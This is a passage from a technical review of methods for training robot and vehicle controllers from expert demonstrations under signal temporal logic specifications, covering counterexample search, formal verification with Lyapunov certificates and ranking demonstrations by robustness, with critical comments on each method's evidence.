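In SGDA, the expert drives each chosen situation from the beginning, so the training data rarely shows how to recover from a mistake that only the learner makes. Dang and colleagues instead start the expert in the middle of the learner's failed run. This is practical because their expert is a program called a model-predictive controller. At every time step, it predicts a short way into the future and solves an optimisation problem to choose the next action. This takes a lot of computing, and a neural network that imitates the controller can run faster and on cheaper hardware. Dang and colleagues first presented the method at a control-engineering conference in December 2023.

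A program can give the right action in thousands of states and needs only computing time to do so. But the method also needs a simulator that can start from any state, including one where the robot is in mid-turn at a particular speed and a human expert could hardly take over.

In *Formal Design of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, a short summary of the work, Dang (2023) names two difficulties in generating the training data. The space of possible behaviours can be infinite, so one needs a way to measure how well the recorded runs represent it. The network must also be very precise in some regions of the state space, while a rough approximation is enough in others. A search for violations can reveal some of the regions that need more precision.

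### From a violating run to new training data

The loop has seven steps:

1. The expert controls the robot from starting states spread over a grid, and the algorithm records the runs.
2. A filter keeps one sample per grid cell.
3. Training fits the network to these samples by minimising the root mean square difference from the expert's actions.
4. A falsification tool searches for runs in which the network violates an STL formula.
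5. The algorithm takes the states along the violating runs, keeps one per cell, and discards those in cells that the training data already covers.
6. The expert takes over from some of the remaining states and finishes the run. The new runs go through the same filter and join the training data.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until a round adds no new data or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The grid divides the state space into equal boxes with sides of length 2ε, so no state is further than ε from the centre of its box in any coordinate. Keeping one sample per box limits the size of the data set and spreads the samples more evenly over the state space. Otherwise, a robot that reaches its target early and stays there would contribute many nearly identical samples, which would dominate the average error. With six state variables and ten boxes along each axis, there are a million boxes, but the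 algorithm fills only some of those that the expert or a failing learner passes through.

Suppose a violating run passes through 30 boxes, 18 of which already contain training data. That leaves 12 candidate states. The algorithm prioritises candidates close to the covered boxes because, according to Dang and colleagues, this helps the network generalise.

A plausible reason for this is that a failed run often begins in familiar states, goes slightly wrong and ends up far away. If the expert takes over just outside the covered region, the expert's run is likely to lead back into that region, so the new behaviour connects with what the network already does well. States near the end of the failed run are less useful, since a policy that corrects the first departure will probably never reach them. However, Dang and colleagues report no comparison with other ways of choosing among the candidates.

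Unlike DAgger, this method queries the expert only when a run violates the specification, and the expert responds with a whole run rather than a single action. The search has a single pass-or-fail target, whereas SGDA has many outcome classes.

The procedure assumes that the expert will do better than the learner from the state where the expert takes over. Dang and colleagues require the expert to satisfy the formula from the normal starting states, but the learner may have brought the robot into a state from which no controller can recover in time. Their algorithm adds the expert's new run to the data without checking it against the formula, although a monitor could do this with almost no computation.

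An earlier method by Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) also retrained a network on counterexamples from a model-predictive controller, but counted a run as a counterexample if it strayed too far from a reference trajectory. Dang and colleagues object that a network can satisfy the requirements without following the expert closely. In some regions it may even settle faster or overshoot less than the expert, which a closeness test would treat as an error but a test against a formula would not.

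### A formula with adjustable thresholds

The test system is a simulated flying robot that moves in a plane using two thrusters. Its six state variables are its two position coordinates, its direction, and the rate of change of each. The task is to bring all six close to zero and keep them there. Dang and colleagues combine the six into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, called the deviation here. The sum combines lengths, angles and speeds without regard to units, so a robot that hovers on target while spinning can have the same deviation as one that is motionless but in the wrong place.

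The specification has two parts:

- The deviation always stays at or below an overshoot limit.
- Whenever the deviation is outside a target region, it enters that region before a deadline and then stays there for a given holding time.

In parametric STL, the overshoot limit, the target region's size, the deadline and the holding time are variables, and assigning each a value gives an ordinary STL formula. For the search, Dang and colleagues set the overshoot limit to 15, the region's size to 2 and the deadline to 14 s. They made the holding time infinite, so the robot had to stay in the region for the rest of each 15 s simulated run.

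These values are deliberately lenient, because the user may not know at the outset how well the expert performs and must choose values that the expert certainly satisfies. Given the ranges in the paper, the starting deviation is at most about 6.4, so a run violates the first part only if the deviation more than doubles. As a result, only serious failures count as counterexamples. A network that settles slowly, or comes to rest at a deviation of 1.5 where the expert reaches 0.5, produces no new data.

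Goyal and Duggirala (2020), who developed a tool for exploring the behaviour of control systems, point out that falsification results are no longer useful when the error threshold or settling time changes. The training loop has the same problem. If the user later wants a target region of size 1, the stored runs can still be checked against this stricter rule, but the search has to be repeated because it did not target violations of that rule.

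### Comparing controllers by the requirements they fail

Variable thresholds also allow a finer comparison of two controllers than pass or fail. If only the deadline and the size of the target region vary, they can be the two axes of a plot, where each point is one requirement, such as "within 2 units by 8 s". A controller passes a requirement if all its runs satisfy it. It may pass "within 2 units by 8 s" and "within 1 unit by 11 s" but fail "within 1 unit by 8 s".

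The formula is monotonic, which here means that relaxing a requirement never turns a pass into a failure. A boundary called a Pareto front therefore separates the passes from the failures. On the front, making the deadline earlier or the target region smaller causes the controller to fail unless the other requirement is relaxed.

Dang and colleagues divide the size of the network's failed region by the size of the expert's. With more than two thresholds, these sizes are volumes. A ratio of 1 means the two controllers fail equally large sets of requirements, and a ratio below 1 means the network fails a smaller set than the expert. The ratio was 2.12 for the first front in their plot, 1.52 for the second and 1.25 for the fifth.

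The plot covers deadlines up to 15 s and region sizes up to 10, an area of 150. If the expert failed on 40 units of that area, the network would have failed on about 85 at first, then 61, and finally 50, so the set of requirements it could not meet shrank from more than twice the size of the expert's to a quarter larger.

Dang and colleagues call the ratio a similarity, but they want it as small as possible, so it measures performance more than resemblance. A network that settles faster than the expert but less precisely can also score 1. The ratio also depends on where the plot's axes end. Suppose both controllers fail for every region smaller than 1 unit, however late the deadline, and that these are their only failures beyond 15 s. Extending the time axis from 15 s to 30 s then adds 15 to both areas, and the ratio falls from 50/40 = 1.25 to 65/55 = 1.18, although neither controller has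 changed.

The areas are also estimates. A controller that fails one requirement fails every stricter one, so each known failure implies failure throughout a rectangle of the plot. The union of these rectangles is never larger than the true failed region, but the ratio of two such areas can be too high or too low because either area may be an underestimate.

### The flying-robot results

The network had six hidden layers of 256 units each and received the robot's state and previous control inputs. Six rounds of training took about 120 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. Overshoot decreased after only two rounds. The network brought the robot near its target at the origin but still could not hold it as close as the expert did.

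Dang and colleagues attribute this to the system's instability at that point, where small errors in the thrust matter most. Two features of the method may also contribute. The filter keeps one sample per box near the origin, as it does elsewhere, although precision matters most there. The search also does not detect weaknesses inside the target region, which has size 2. A finer grid and a stricter formula might help, and Dang and colleagues suggest a finer grid when the ratio is still too high.

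The fall from 2.12 to 1.25 shows that the network improved as its data set grew, but some of this improvement would probably have come from any additional expert runs. The paper doesn't compare the method with behaviour cloning or DAgger using the same amount of expert data, so we can't tell how much the counterexamples contributed. It also doesn't report how the results vary across random seeds, or how much faster the network is than the controller it replaces, although speed was the reason for training it.

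No later paper appears to supply these comparisons. *Internship Report* (Sekar, 2024) describes a student project at Dang's laboratory that applied the loop to a simulated water tank with two experts, a fast controller that tends to overshoot and a slow one that doesn't. At each step, a switching rule chose which expert the network should imitate. The project did not achieve the training results it aimed for. Sekar blames the simulation and recording software, which lost data at the start of runs, so the outcome is weak evidence about the loop.

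### What it means when the search stops

The algorithm ends with one of three messages:

- "No counter-example found" means that the falsification tool did not find a violation. This is the successful case.
- "Counter-examples do not add new data" means that the network still violates the formula, but only in boxes that already contain training data. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that the grid is too coarse. The network may also have failed to fit the data it has.
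- "New data available for training" means that the algorithm reached its maximum number of rounds while it was still finding useful data. The user can continue from there.

A falsification search can miss violations, so finding none does not prove that the controller meets its specification. A robustness score helps when the starting states that lead to violations are surrounded by ones that nearly do, because the optimiser can then follow decreasing scores towards a violation. It helps much less if the network performs well almost everywhere and fails only in one narrow band of starting states.

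Suppose the network fails only when the robot's initial direction lies in a band 0.01 radians wide, out of a range of 5 radians. The band covers 0.2% of all starts, so 1,000 random runs would have about a 14% chance of missing it. If the failure also requires an initial speed in a particular 1% of its range, the chance of missing it rises to 98%. An optimiser usually does better than random sampling, but we can't tell how much better without knowing the shape of the failing region.

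An advantage of random testing is that it can bound how often the network fails. After 1,000 random runs without a violation, one can say with 95% confidence that the network fails in at most about 0.3% of starts drawn in the same way. This calculation does not apply to runs chosen by an optimiser, because they are not a random sample.

Dang and colleagues therefore also measure coverage. They divide the state space into a finer grid and compute the share of boxes that the training and search runs have visited. A low share shows that large areas remain untested. A high share is reassuring, but the network may still fail from other states in a visited box. The paper gives no coverage figure for the flying robot.

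When one search tool finds no violation, another may still find one. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) reports on a recurring competition in which such tools search for violations of given requirements, and *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) presents a tool intended to find counterexamples that are hard to detect. Dang and colleagues describe a failed search as their "strongest evidence", which is more accurate than their earlier statement that falsification can help to provide "correctness guarantees". Only a verifier can rule out violations altogether, and it can also supply counterexamples for training.

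### When the formula corrects the policy

An expert's answer to a counterexample is useful only if the expert can do the task properly. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider demonstrations that are faulty or incomplete. In their main example, a person remotely controls a robot to pour the contents of a cup into a container. The person often tips the cup too early because it is hard to see from a distance when it is in position. Another demonstration may repeat the mistake, but the person can easily state the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container".

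The policy is a neural network that takes the gripper's starting pose and the positions of the objects. It outputs the weights of a dynamic movement primitive, a set of equations that pull the gripper towards a goal while a weighted sum of simple curves bends its path. The whole movement is therefore fixed before the robot starts, which makes it easy to compute how a change in the network would alter every point on the path. The flying robot's network instead chooses a new action at every step, and small errors can accumulate.

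Training minimises the sum of two losses. The imitation loss is the average squared distance between the learned path and the demonstrated one. The constraint loss measures how badly the learned path violates an LTL formula whose basic statements compare numbers. For "A ≤ B", the loss is A − B if A is larger, and zero otherwise. For "and" and "always", it is the largest loss among the parts, and for "or" and "eventually", it is the smallest.

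For the rule "always at least 2 m away", a run whose smallest distance is 1.8 m has a constraint loss of 0.2. If the smallest distance is 2.1 m, robustness is +0.1 and rises further with a wider margin, but the constraint loss is zero and stays zero. Once the path satisfies the rule, only the imitation loss still affects it.

Gradient-based training needs a smooth loss, but an ordinary maximum is not smooth. Innes and Ramamoorthy replace it with γ·ln(Σ e^(*x*/γ)), where the sum runs over the individual losses *x*. This expression is smooth and approaches the true maximum as γ gets smaller. They use a similar expression for the minimum. In the limit of small γ, a constraint loss of zero guarantees that the path satisfies the formula, but only for the input that produced it.

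To extend this to other inputs, the training includes a search for counterexamples:

1. Take the input of a demonstration, and pick a random point close to it.
2. Move this point in small steps so that the path violates the formula more, without letting it leave the neighbourhood.
3. Compute the constraint loss at the resulting point and the imitation loss at the original input.
4. Change the network to reduce the sum of the two.

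The correction comes from the gradient of the formula, not from the demonstrator, who never sees the counterexample. The gradient shows how to change the path so that it violates the rule less.

### Simulated curves and a PR-2 robot

Innes and Ramamoorthy first tested the combined loss on random curves in a unit square. The four rules were to avoid an object, visit two given points, stay within a horizontal band, and keep below a speed limit. They then applied the method to a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, using virtual-reality controllers to record the demonstrations. In one task, the robot poured rubber ducks from a cup into a container. In the other, it reached for a red cube, and they later added the rules "avoid the purple bowl" and "visit the green cube".

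The table gives both losses for policies trained without and with the rule:

| Task | Imitation loss, without → with | Constraint loss, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0046 → 0.0127 | 0.0695 → 0.0003 |
| Visit two points | 0.0035 → 0.0228 | 0.1257 → 0.0228 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0048 → 0.0079 | 0.0272 → 0.0002 |
| Keep below a speed limit | 0.0040 → 0.0045 | 0.0098 → 0.0090 |
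| PR-2, pouring | 0.0033 → 0.0293 | 0.0833 → 0.0038 |
| PR-2, reaching | 0.0059 → 0.0710 | 0.1143 → 0.0104 |

The method almost eliminated violations of the first and third rules. The constraint loss fell by only 8% for the speed limit and by 82% for the two points. Innes and Ramamoorthy write that the method almost eliminated violations in all four simulated tasks, but these figures don't support that. On the PR-2, the constraint loss fell by more than 90% in both tasks, while the imitation loss grew by factors of about 9 and 12. Some of this growth is intended, since a path that visits an extra cube has to leave the demonstrated path.

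A second experiment tested whether the search for counterexamples helps with new inputs. For each rule, Innes and Ramamoorthy trained on 100 demonstrations and measured the constraint loss on 20 unseen inputs:

| Rule | No rule in training | Rule on demonstration inputs only | Rule with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two points | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
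| Stay within a band | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Keep below a speed limit | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the rule at all. The counterexamples add little for two of the rules and somewhat more for avoiding an object, but they reduce the remaining loss for the band by a factor of about ten. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that few of the demonstrations crossed the edge of the band, so training on the demonstrated inputs alone provided little information about it. If so, the search is most useful where the data contains few violations. However, it covered only inputs close to the demonstrated ones, because each coordinate could change by at most 0.01.

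These results are average losses, so they do not show how many paths fully satisfied a rule. The PR-2 results do not include counts of spilled ducks or successful attempts.

### What the expert's answer would have added

Following a formula's gradient reduces the violation, but the gradient doesn't show how an expert would reduce it. If an obstacle blocks the path, passing it on the left or the right can satisfy "avoid the object" equally well. An expert might choose the left because it leaves more room for the elbow. The formula doesn't include elbow room, so the policy will take whichever side is closer to the demonstration. This is reasonable near the demonstrated input, where the old path is still a good guide. Further away, the old path may no longer suit the situation, and an expert's answer would be more useful.

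The pouring task produced an unexpected solution of this kind. The formula had the form "if the cup is far from the container and above it, keep the cup upright". The robot could satisfy it by keeping the cup upright for longer, or by bringing the cup close to the container sooner so that the condition no longer applied. It corrected an early wobble and delayed the full tip, but it also moved the cup towards the container earlier, because that let it stay closer to the demonstrated tipping movement. The faster approach is harmless when pouring ducks, but with a full cup of hot liquid it might cause a spill, and nothing in the formula would prevent that.

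Rules with an "if" are also difficult for a falsifier, since a run in which the condition never arises satisfies the rule without testing anything. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) look for encounters in which a simulated ship breaks the give-way rules of the international collision regulations. They deal with the problem by splitting the robustness in two. The optimiser first moves the two ships towards an encounter to which the rule applies, then looks for a missing or late manoeuvre.

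Their ships learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with a numerical reward. The counterexamples become training situations, and the reward penalises violations and pays for progress towards a goal. No expert shows how to give way and still arrive. Müller and colleagues compared this with training on random encounters, using ten seeds and three different search methods:

| Measure | Random training encounters | Training on counterexamples |
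|---|---|---|
| Rule kept where it applied, random test encounters | 78% | 89–90% |
| Rule kept where it applied, test encounters from the search | 36% | 72–73% |
| Goal reached, random test encounters | 75% | 44–47% |

The ships trained on counterexamples followed the rule much more reliably, but reached their goal far less often. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The balance of the reward and the difficulty of the training encounters may both matter, and the learning settings had been tuned for the ships trained on random encounters. Training on an expert's runs could reduce the number of ships that miss their goal, because those runs would show how to finish the task while satisfying the rule.

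*Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) keeps some of this information by using expert demonstrations alongside an STL loss. It searches for counterexamples across starting states and environments, and its policy reacts to the path so far, unlike the fixed movements of Innes and Ramamoorthy. The demonstrations guide training towards a better solution than the formula alone would, but the expert still doesn't respond to the counterexamples. According to the paper, training isn't guaranteed to converge or to remove every violating situation, so the method also adjusts the controller while it is running.

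## Collecting demonstrations until a verifier accepts the policy

Dang and colleagues' loop can end with a proof if a verifier replaces the search. Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia (2019) designed such a loop in *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties*, although their own experiments still used a search. Their expert, called the demonstrator, is again a model-predictive controller. The specification, "eventually *goal*", requires that the robot eventually reach a goal region from every state in a given starting set.

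The policy is a weighted sum of functions that the user picks in advance, such as a car's speed or the sine of an angle. Learning means finding the weights:

1. The learner picks weights that agree with all of the expert's answers so far.
2. The verifier either accepts the resulting policy, which ends the loop, or returns a run that violates the specification.
3. The algorithm follows this run from its start and queries the expert at each state, until it reaches one where the expert rules out the policy's action.
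4. This state and the expert's answer join the training data, and the next round begins.

DAgger would add every state of the failed run to the data, whereas this loop adds only one, where the policy took an action the expert does not allow. If the expert is correct, step 3 always finds such a state, because a policy that took only allowed actions throughout the run would have reached the goal.

### A range of actions instead of one

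The expert's answer is a set of acceptable actions. A model-predictive controller minimises a cost, which here grows with the distance from the target and the control effort. The lowest total cost it can achieve from a state *x* is called the cost-to-go, V(*x*). The expert's action *e* lowers V at a certain rate, but other actions lower it too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues accept any action *u* that lowers V at least λ times as fast, where λ is a number between 0 and 1:

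∇V(*x*) · F(*x*, *u*) ≤ λ · ∇V(*x*) · F(*x*, *e*)

F gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the gradient of V, so each side is a negative rate of change of V.

Suppose a cart with a top speed of 1 m/s has to reach a point on a track, and V is the square of its distance from that point. At 2 m the expert drives towards the point at 1 m/s, and at 0.5 m it drives at 0.5 m/s. The policy is "speed = *w* × distance". Copying the first answer requires *w* = 0.5 and the second requires *w* = 1, so no policy of this form matches both. With λ = 0.1, the expert accepts any speed from 0.1 to 1 m/s at 2 m, and from 0.05 to 1 m/s at 0.5 m. Every *w* from 0.1 to 0.5 satisfies both conditions.

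The wider range allows slower policies. Suppose V starts at 10 and the expert lowers it by at least 0.5 per second, so the expert arrives within 20 seconds. A policy that stays within the accepted range lowers V by at least 0.05 per second, so it is only guaranteed to arrive within 200 seconds.

### How each answer narrows the choice

In the cart example, each answer limits *w* to an interval. With many weights, each answer is a set of linear inequalities, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron. The learner chooses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. The next counterexample rules out this centre and everything on one side of it, which shrinks the largest ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of its volume. The loop stops without an accepted policy once the remaining polyhedron is too small to hold a ball of a chosen radius.

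The number of rounds therefore grows at most linearly with the number of weights, as Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018) proved in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*. For weights between −100 and 100 and a radius of 0.001, the bound is about 98 rounds per weight. The 2019 paper also claims linear growth, but the formula it gives grows quadratically.

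If the algorithm stops without finding a policy, then no policy of the chosen form agrees with this expert by a sufficient margin. A policy of that form might still reach the goal, for example by first moving away from the target and then approaching it, but the expert would reject it.

### The car and the ducted fan

In the first case study, a simulated car follows a road at about 10 m/s. Its state is its sideways distance from the middle of the road, its speed relative to 10 m/s, its heading and the tangent of its steering angle. It starts up to 2 m off the middle and up to 2 m/s too fast or too slow, and has to bring all four values within 0.1 of zero. The loop used 16 demonstrations to find a policy with ten weights. This took ten rounds, far below the bound of roughly 980, and about a minute on a laptop.

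Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then used a single policy to control several cars that did not interact. With four cars, the system had 16 state variables and the policy had 136 weights. The loop took 62 rounds and just under two hours, 95% of which was spent on the expert queries in step 3. The number of demonstrations added to the data therefore understates how often the algorithm consults the expert. A person could hardly answer so many queries, and would find it even harder to supply the gradient of a cost.

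The second case study is a model of the Caltech ducted fan, a wing with a thrust fan that can be tilted. The model has five state variables, and the task is to settle into steady forward flight. The policy combined seven terms and their pairwise products, and the loop found suitable weights with 46 demonstrations. When the terms did not include the sine and cosine of the wing's angle, the loop stopped after 20 rounds without finding suitable weights.

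For comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted policies to the expert's actions by linear regression, using 10 to 1,000 expert runs. Every policy failed from some starting state. As in the cart example, the expert often used the maximum input, which a weighted sum cannot copy well. The comparison shows the value of accepting a range of actions and choosing states by counterexample, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, and it doesn't include DAgger.

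### What an accepted policy guarantees

Neither case study in the 2019 paper produced a proof, although the abstract refers to "formally-verified policies". The verifier in both was a falsifier that ran a million simulations from random starting states and 1,000 optimised searches. If it found no violation, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues called the policy "likely correct".

With a verifier that accepts only what it can prove, the guarantee would be that every run of the model that starts in the given set reaches the goal region at some time. It includes no deadline, no requirement to stay in the region and no restriction on the route. A car that swings ten metres off the road and then comes back satisfies it. The assumptions play different roles:

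| Assumption | What depends on it | In the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts only policies it can prove correct | The guarantee | Not met, since a falsifier did the checking |
| The equations describe the robot, and the policy receives its exact state | Whether the guarantee applies to the real robot | The car's policy also worked from some random starts in a more detailed simulator |
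| The expert reaches the goal from every state, and V falls all the way | Whether the loop finds a policy | The researchers adjusted the cost by trial and error on sampled starts |
| Some weighted sum of the chosen functions agrees with the expert | Whether the loop finds a policy | Met for the fan only after adding sine and cosine |
| The inputs enter the equations linearly | Whether the expert's answers are linear inequalities | The fan's inputs had to be rewritten |

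A faulty expert can therefore make the loop fail, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a bad policy.

The 2018 version of the loop did use a verifier that gives proofs. The loop learns a control Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. At every state other than the target, some available action lowers the function's value, and a controller that always picks such an action brings the robot to the target. The verifier handles only polynomial equations. In one example, the controller has to bring a cart on a spring to rest by rotating a weighted arm, and the cart's equations contain a sine. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan replaced the sine with a cubic polynomial, so the proof applies to the equations with the cubic in them.

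### Why the policies and robots are so simple

The learner requires the policy to be a weighted sum. In a neural network, the weights of one layer multiply the previous layer's outputs, so the expert's answers no longer define a polyhedron and the bound on the number of rounds does not apply. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left neural networks to future work.

The verifier is the harder obstacle because it has to cover a continuous region. Dividing the range of each state variable into 100 parts gives 10^8 boxes for four variables and 10^24 for twelve. Modern verifiers need far fewer because they can often check a large box at once, but the computation still grows steeply with the number of variables. The four-car experiment had 16 state variables, but it used simulations instead of proofs, so it doesn't show how many variables a proof can handle.

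Longer runs are also harder to verify, because a verifier that follows a run step by step to prove that it arrives needs a copy of the network for every time step. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained a network to dock one spacecraft with another. Docking took 50 steps or more on average. They avoided the copies by training a second network, called a certificate, whose output is low at the starting states and high at unsafe states, and falls at every step until the spacecraft docks. The verifier then has to check only one step from each state.

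### Neural controllers with a verifier in the loop

The spacecraft has four state variables and must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. Whenever the verifier found a state that violated the certificate's conditions, Mandal and colleagues added nearby points to the training data and retrained both networks. The basic method succeeded once in 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each. Fixing the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions extended the proofs to starting areas 6 m across. A sequence of five controllers, each steering the spacecraft into the area that the previous proof covered, extended the proofs to areas 22 m across in about 5.7 hours. The controllers had only two layers of 20 neurons because Mandal and colleagues wanted the smallest networks that would let the loop finish in a reasonable time.

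Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, tested how far proofs reach as the number of state variables grows. They trained each controller together with a Lyapunov function:

| State variables | System | What they established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Four benchmark systems | Proof that every run from a region ends up close to the target | 3–4 seconds |
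| 4 | Pole balanced on a cart | The same | 21 hours |
| 6 | Drone moving in a plane | Proof only that runs never leave a certain region | 58 hours |
| 12 | Drone in three dimensions | More than a million sampled runs reached the target | No proof |

An older verifier needed between two minutes and eleven hours for the two-variable systems, so verification has become much faster. But full proofs in these experiments were still limited to systems with at most four variables. On the 12-variable drone, a longer search often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, even though every sampled run succeeded.

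*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) moved the verifier into the training loss. At each training step, the verifier computes boxes that are certain to contain every state the robot can reach, and the loss penalises boxes that overlap an obstacle. For a drone with six state variables, the boxes avoided two obstacles for all 20 time steps. A proof over 20 steps is easier than one for unlimited time, which partly explains why the method worked with six variables. Later work is still restricted to small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves stability for the Lorenz system, which has three variables, with a single layer of 80 neurons.

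None of these controllers learned by imitation. Mandal and colleagues started from reinforcement learning, while the other two 2025 methods train on losses derived from the robot's equations. Their counterexamples are states where a mathematical condition fails, and no expert demonstrates what to do there. In Li and colleagues' tests on the cart and the planar drone, training on counterexamples from the outset never produced a working controller, so the method needs a good initial controller. Expert demonstrations might provide one, and Chaudhury and colleagues name imitation learning as future work.

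Some imitation methods provide a guarantee without using a verifier. In *Globally Stable Neural Imitation Policies*, Abyaneh, Sosa Guzmán and Lin (2024) designed a network that learns the policy and a Lyapunov function together, which ensures that the policy is stable. They ran the policies on a real robot arm. However, stability only means that the arm settles at its target, and the guarantee is not used to choose the demonstrations.

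### Richer rules, smaller systems

All of these proofs concern simple rules such as reaching a goal, avoiding a region or settling at a point. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that support richer specifications usually scale less well and require stronger assumptions about the robot and its policy. They divide verification methods into three groups. Methods that replace the world with a finite set of states can handle almost any temporal-logic formula, including "visit both offices again and again", but the number of states grows very quickly and the finite model is rarely realistic. Methods that compute reachable states scale better and mostly prove that a robot reaches one region while avoiding another. Certificates scale best, but typically prove only that a robot stays within a region or converges to a target.

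The good rating for certificates needs a qualification because Li and colleagues' results show that verifying them becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Manganaris and colleagues note that a learned certificate may violate its own conditions if no one verifies it.

Current robot policies are even further from what verifiers can handle. Many verification tools accept only small or moderately deep feedforward networks, but leading policies use transformers and diffusion models. Camera images make verification harder because the proof also needs a model of what the camera will show. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses an image generator in place of the real camera and, as its title indicates, provides only a partly probabilistic guarantee.

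## Ranking and weighting demonstrations by how well they satisfy a specification

The methods so far collect new data, so an expert or a controller must still be available. With a fixed set of recordings, the simplest way to use a specification is to discard the recordings that violate it. But this removes much of the data if two of only five recordings fail, and it loses information about what went wrong. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) instead uses STL to rank the demonstrations by quality. The ranking defines a reward, which the robot learns to maximize through reinforcement learning.

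### Scoring a demonstration

The user writes one STL formula for each requirement, and a monitor computes the robustness of every demonstration for every formula. Some formulas measure metres and others seconds, so the method rescales all values to a common range such as −1 to 1. (The choice of scale can change the ranking.)

The user also draws a graph with arrows from more important requirements to less important ones. The weight of a requirement is the total number of requirements minus the number above it in the graph. A demonstration's score is the sum of its robustness values, each multiplied by the weight of the corresponding requirement.

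A rule that must hold belongs at the top of the graph, and a merely desirable property belongs below it. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a hole in the floor. "Keep away from the hole" and "reach the goal" must hold, while "arrive quickly" is desirable. With arrows from each of the first two to the third, the weights are 3, 3 and 1. Here are three invented demonstrations, one of which puts a wheel over the edge of the hole:

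| Demonstration | Keep away from the hole | Reach the goal | Arrive quickly | Plain sum | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful and slow | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| B, close and fast | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| C, over the edge | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The plain sum ranks C above A because C is fast, while the weighted score ranks C last. But weights alone don't guarantee that a demonstration that breaks a mandatory rule will rank low. If C had reached the goal with a margin of 1.0 instead of 0.5, its weighted score would be 3.3, and it would rank first despite breaking such a rule. The method therefore also has to treat violations separately when it turns scores into rewards.

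### From ranks to rewards

Each state in a demonstration that satisfies the specification gets a positive reward, and the rewards increase over the demonstration. This draws the learner towards the end of the task. States in a demonstration that violates the specification get negative rewards. The demonstration's rank scales the rewards, so better demonstrations have more influence.

Suppose each of the three demonstrations has four states, and the reward rises in equal steps up to the demonstration's score. Suppose also that the ranks give A, B and C shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A's states then get rewards of 0.35, 0.70, 1.05 and 1.40, and B's get 0.21, 0.42, 0.63 and 0.83. C contributes negative rewards, which discourage the robot from driving where C drove.

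In a small grid, the robot may revisit the exact states in the demonstrations. A robot arm almost never does, so a regression model has to estimate rewards for states that no demonstration contains. The robot does not have to copy the expert's actions during reinforcement learning, so it could learn to combine most of A's distance from the hole with some of B's speed.

### Fewer demonstrations than inverse reinforcement learning

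Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from demonstrations, but normally without a formula. It looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE-IRL) treats flawed demonstrations as noisy versions of the best behaviour, so it needs many demonstrations to average out the noise. The ranking method outperformed MCE-IRL in the 2021 experiments, which used grid worlds and tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments.

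*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) gives the clearest figures for this comparison, using an extended version of the method. The task was Frozen Lake, a Gym grid world in which the learner must reach a goal, avoid unsafe cells and take as few steps as possible. The extended method achieved a 100% success rate with five handmade demonstrations of varying quality. Under the same conditions, MCE-IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations on a 4 × 4 grid and 300 on an 8 × 8 grid. An earlier method that combined inverse reinforcement learning with a different temporal logic used more than 1,000 on the larger grid.

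Puranic and colleagues say inverse reinforcement learning needs many demonstrations because the unsafe cells are scattered over the map and must appear often in the data before it can recognise them. The STL method gets its information about unsafe cells from the formula. The comparison therefore shows that writing three rules can replace many demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the method extracts more from each demonstration. The paper doesn't test the formulas without demonstrations, which would have helped to separate the two effects, since reinforcement learning can often solve a grid this small from a reward for reaching the goal.

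### Learning the order of importance

Drawing the graph by hand becomes impractical when there are many requirements. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) therefore introduces PeGLearn, an algorithm that infers the graph from the demonstrations. For each demonstration, it compares the robustness values of every pair of requirements. If the two values differ by more than a small threshold, it draws an arrow from the requirement with the higher value to the one with the lower value and labels the arrow with the difference. It then averages the labels over all demonstrations and offsets opposing arrows against each other.

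Apart from the effect of the threshold, this amounts to ordering the requirements by their average robustness. The order therefore reflects what the demonstrators did well, which may not be what matters most. In the example above, the averages are 0.57 for arriving quickly, 0.5 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for keeping away from the hole. With a threshold of 0.05, their respective weights become 3, 2 and 1, and the scores become 1.7 for A, 3.2 for B and 3.5 for C. This ranks C, which went over the edge, above both B and the careful demonstration, A.

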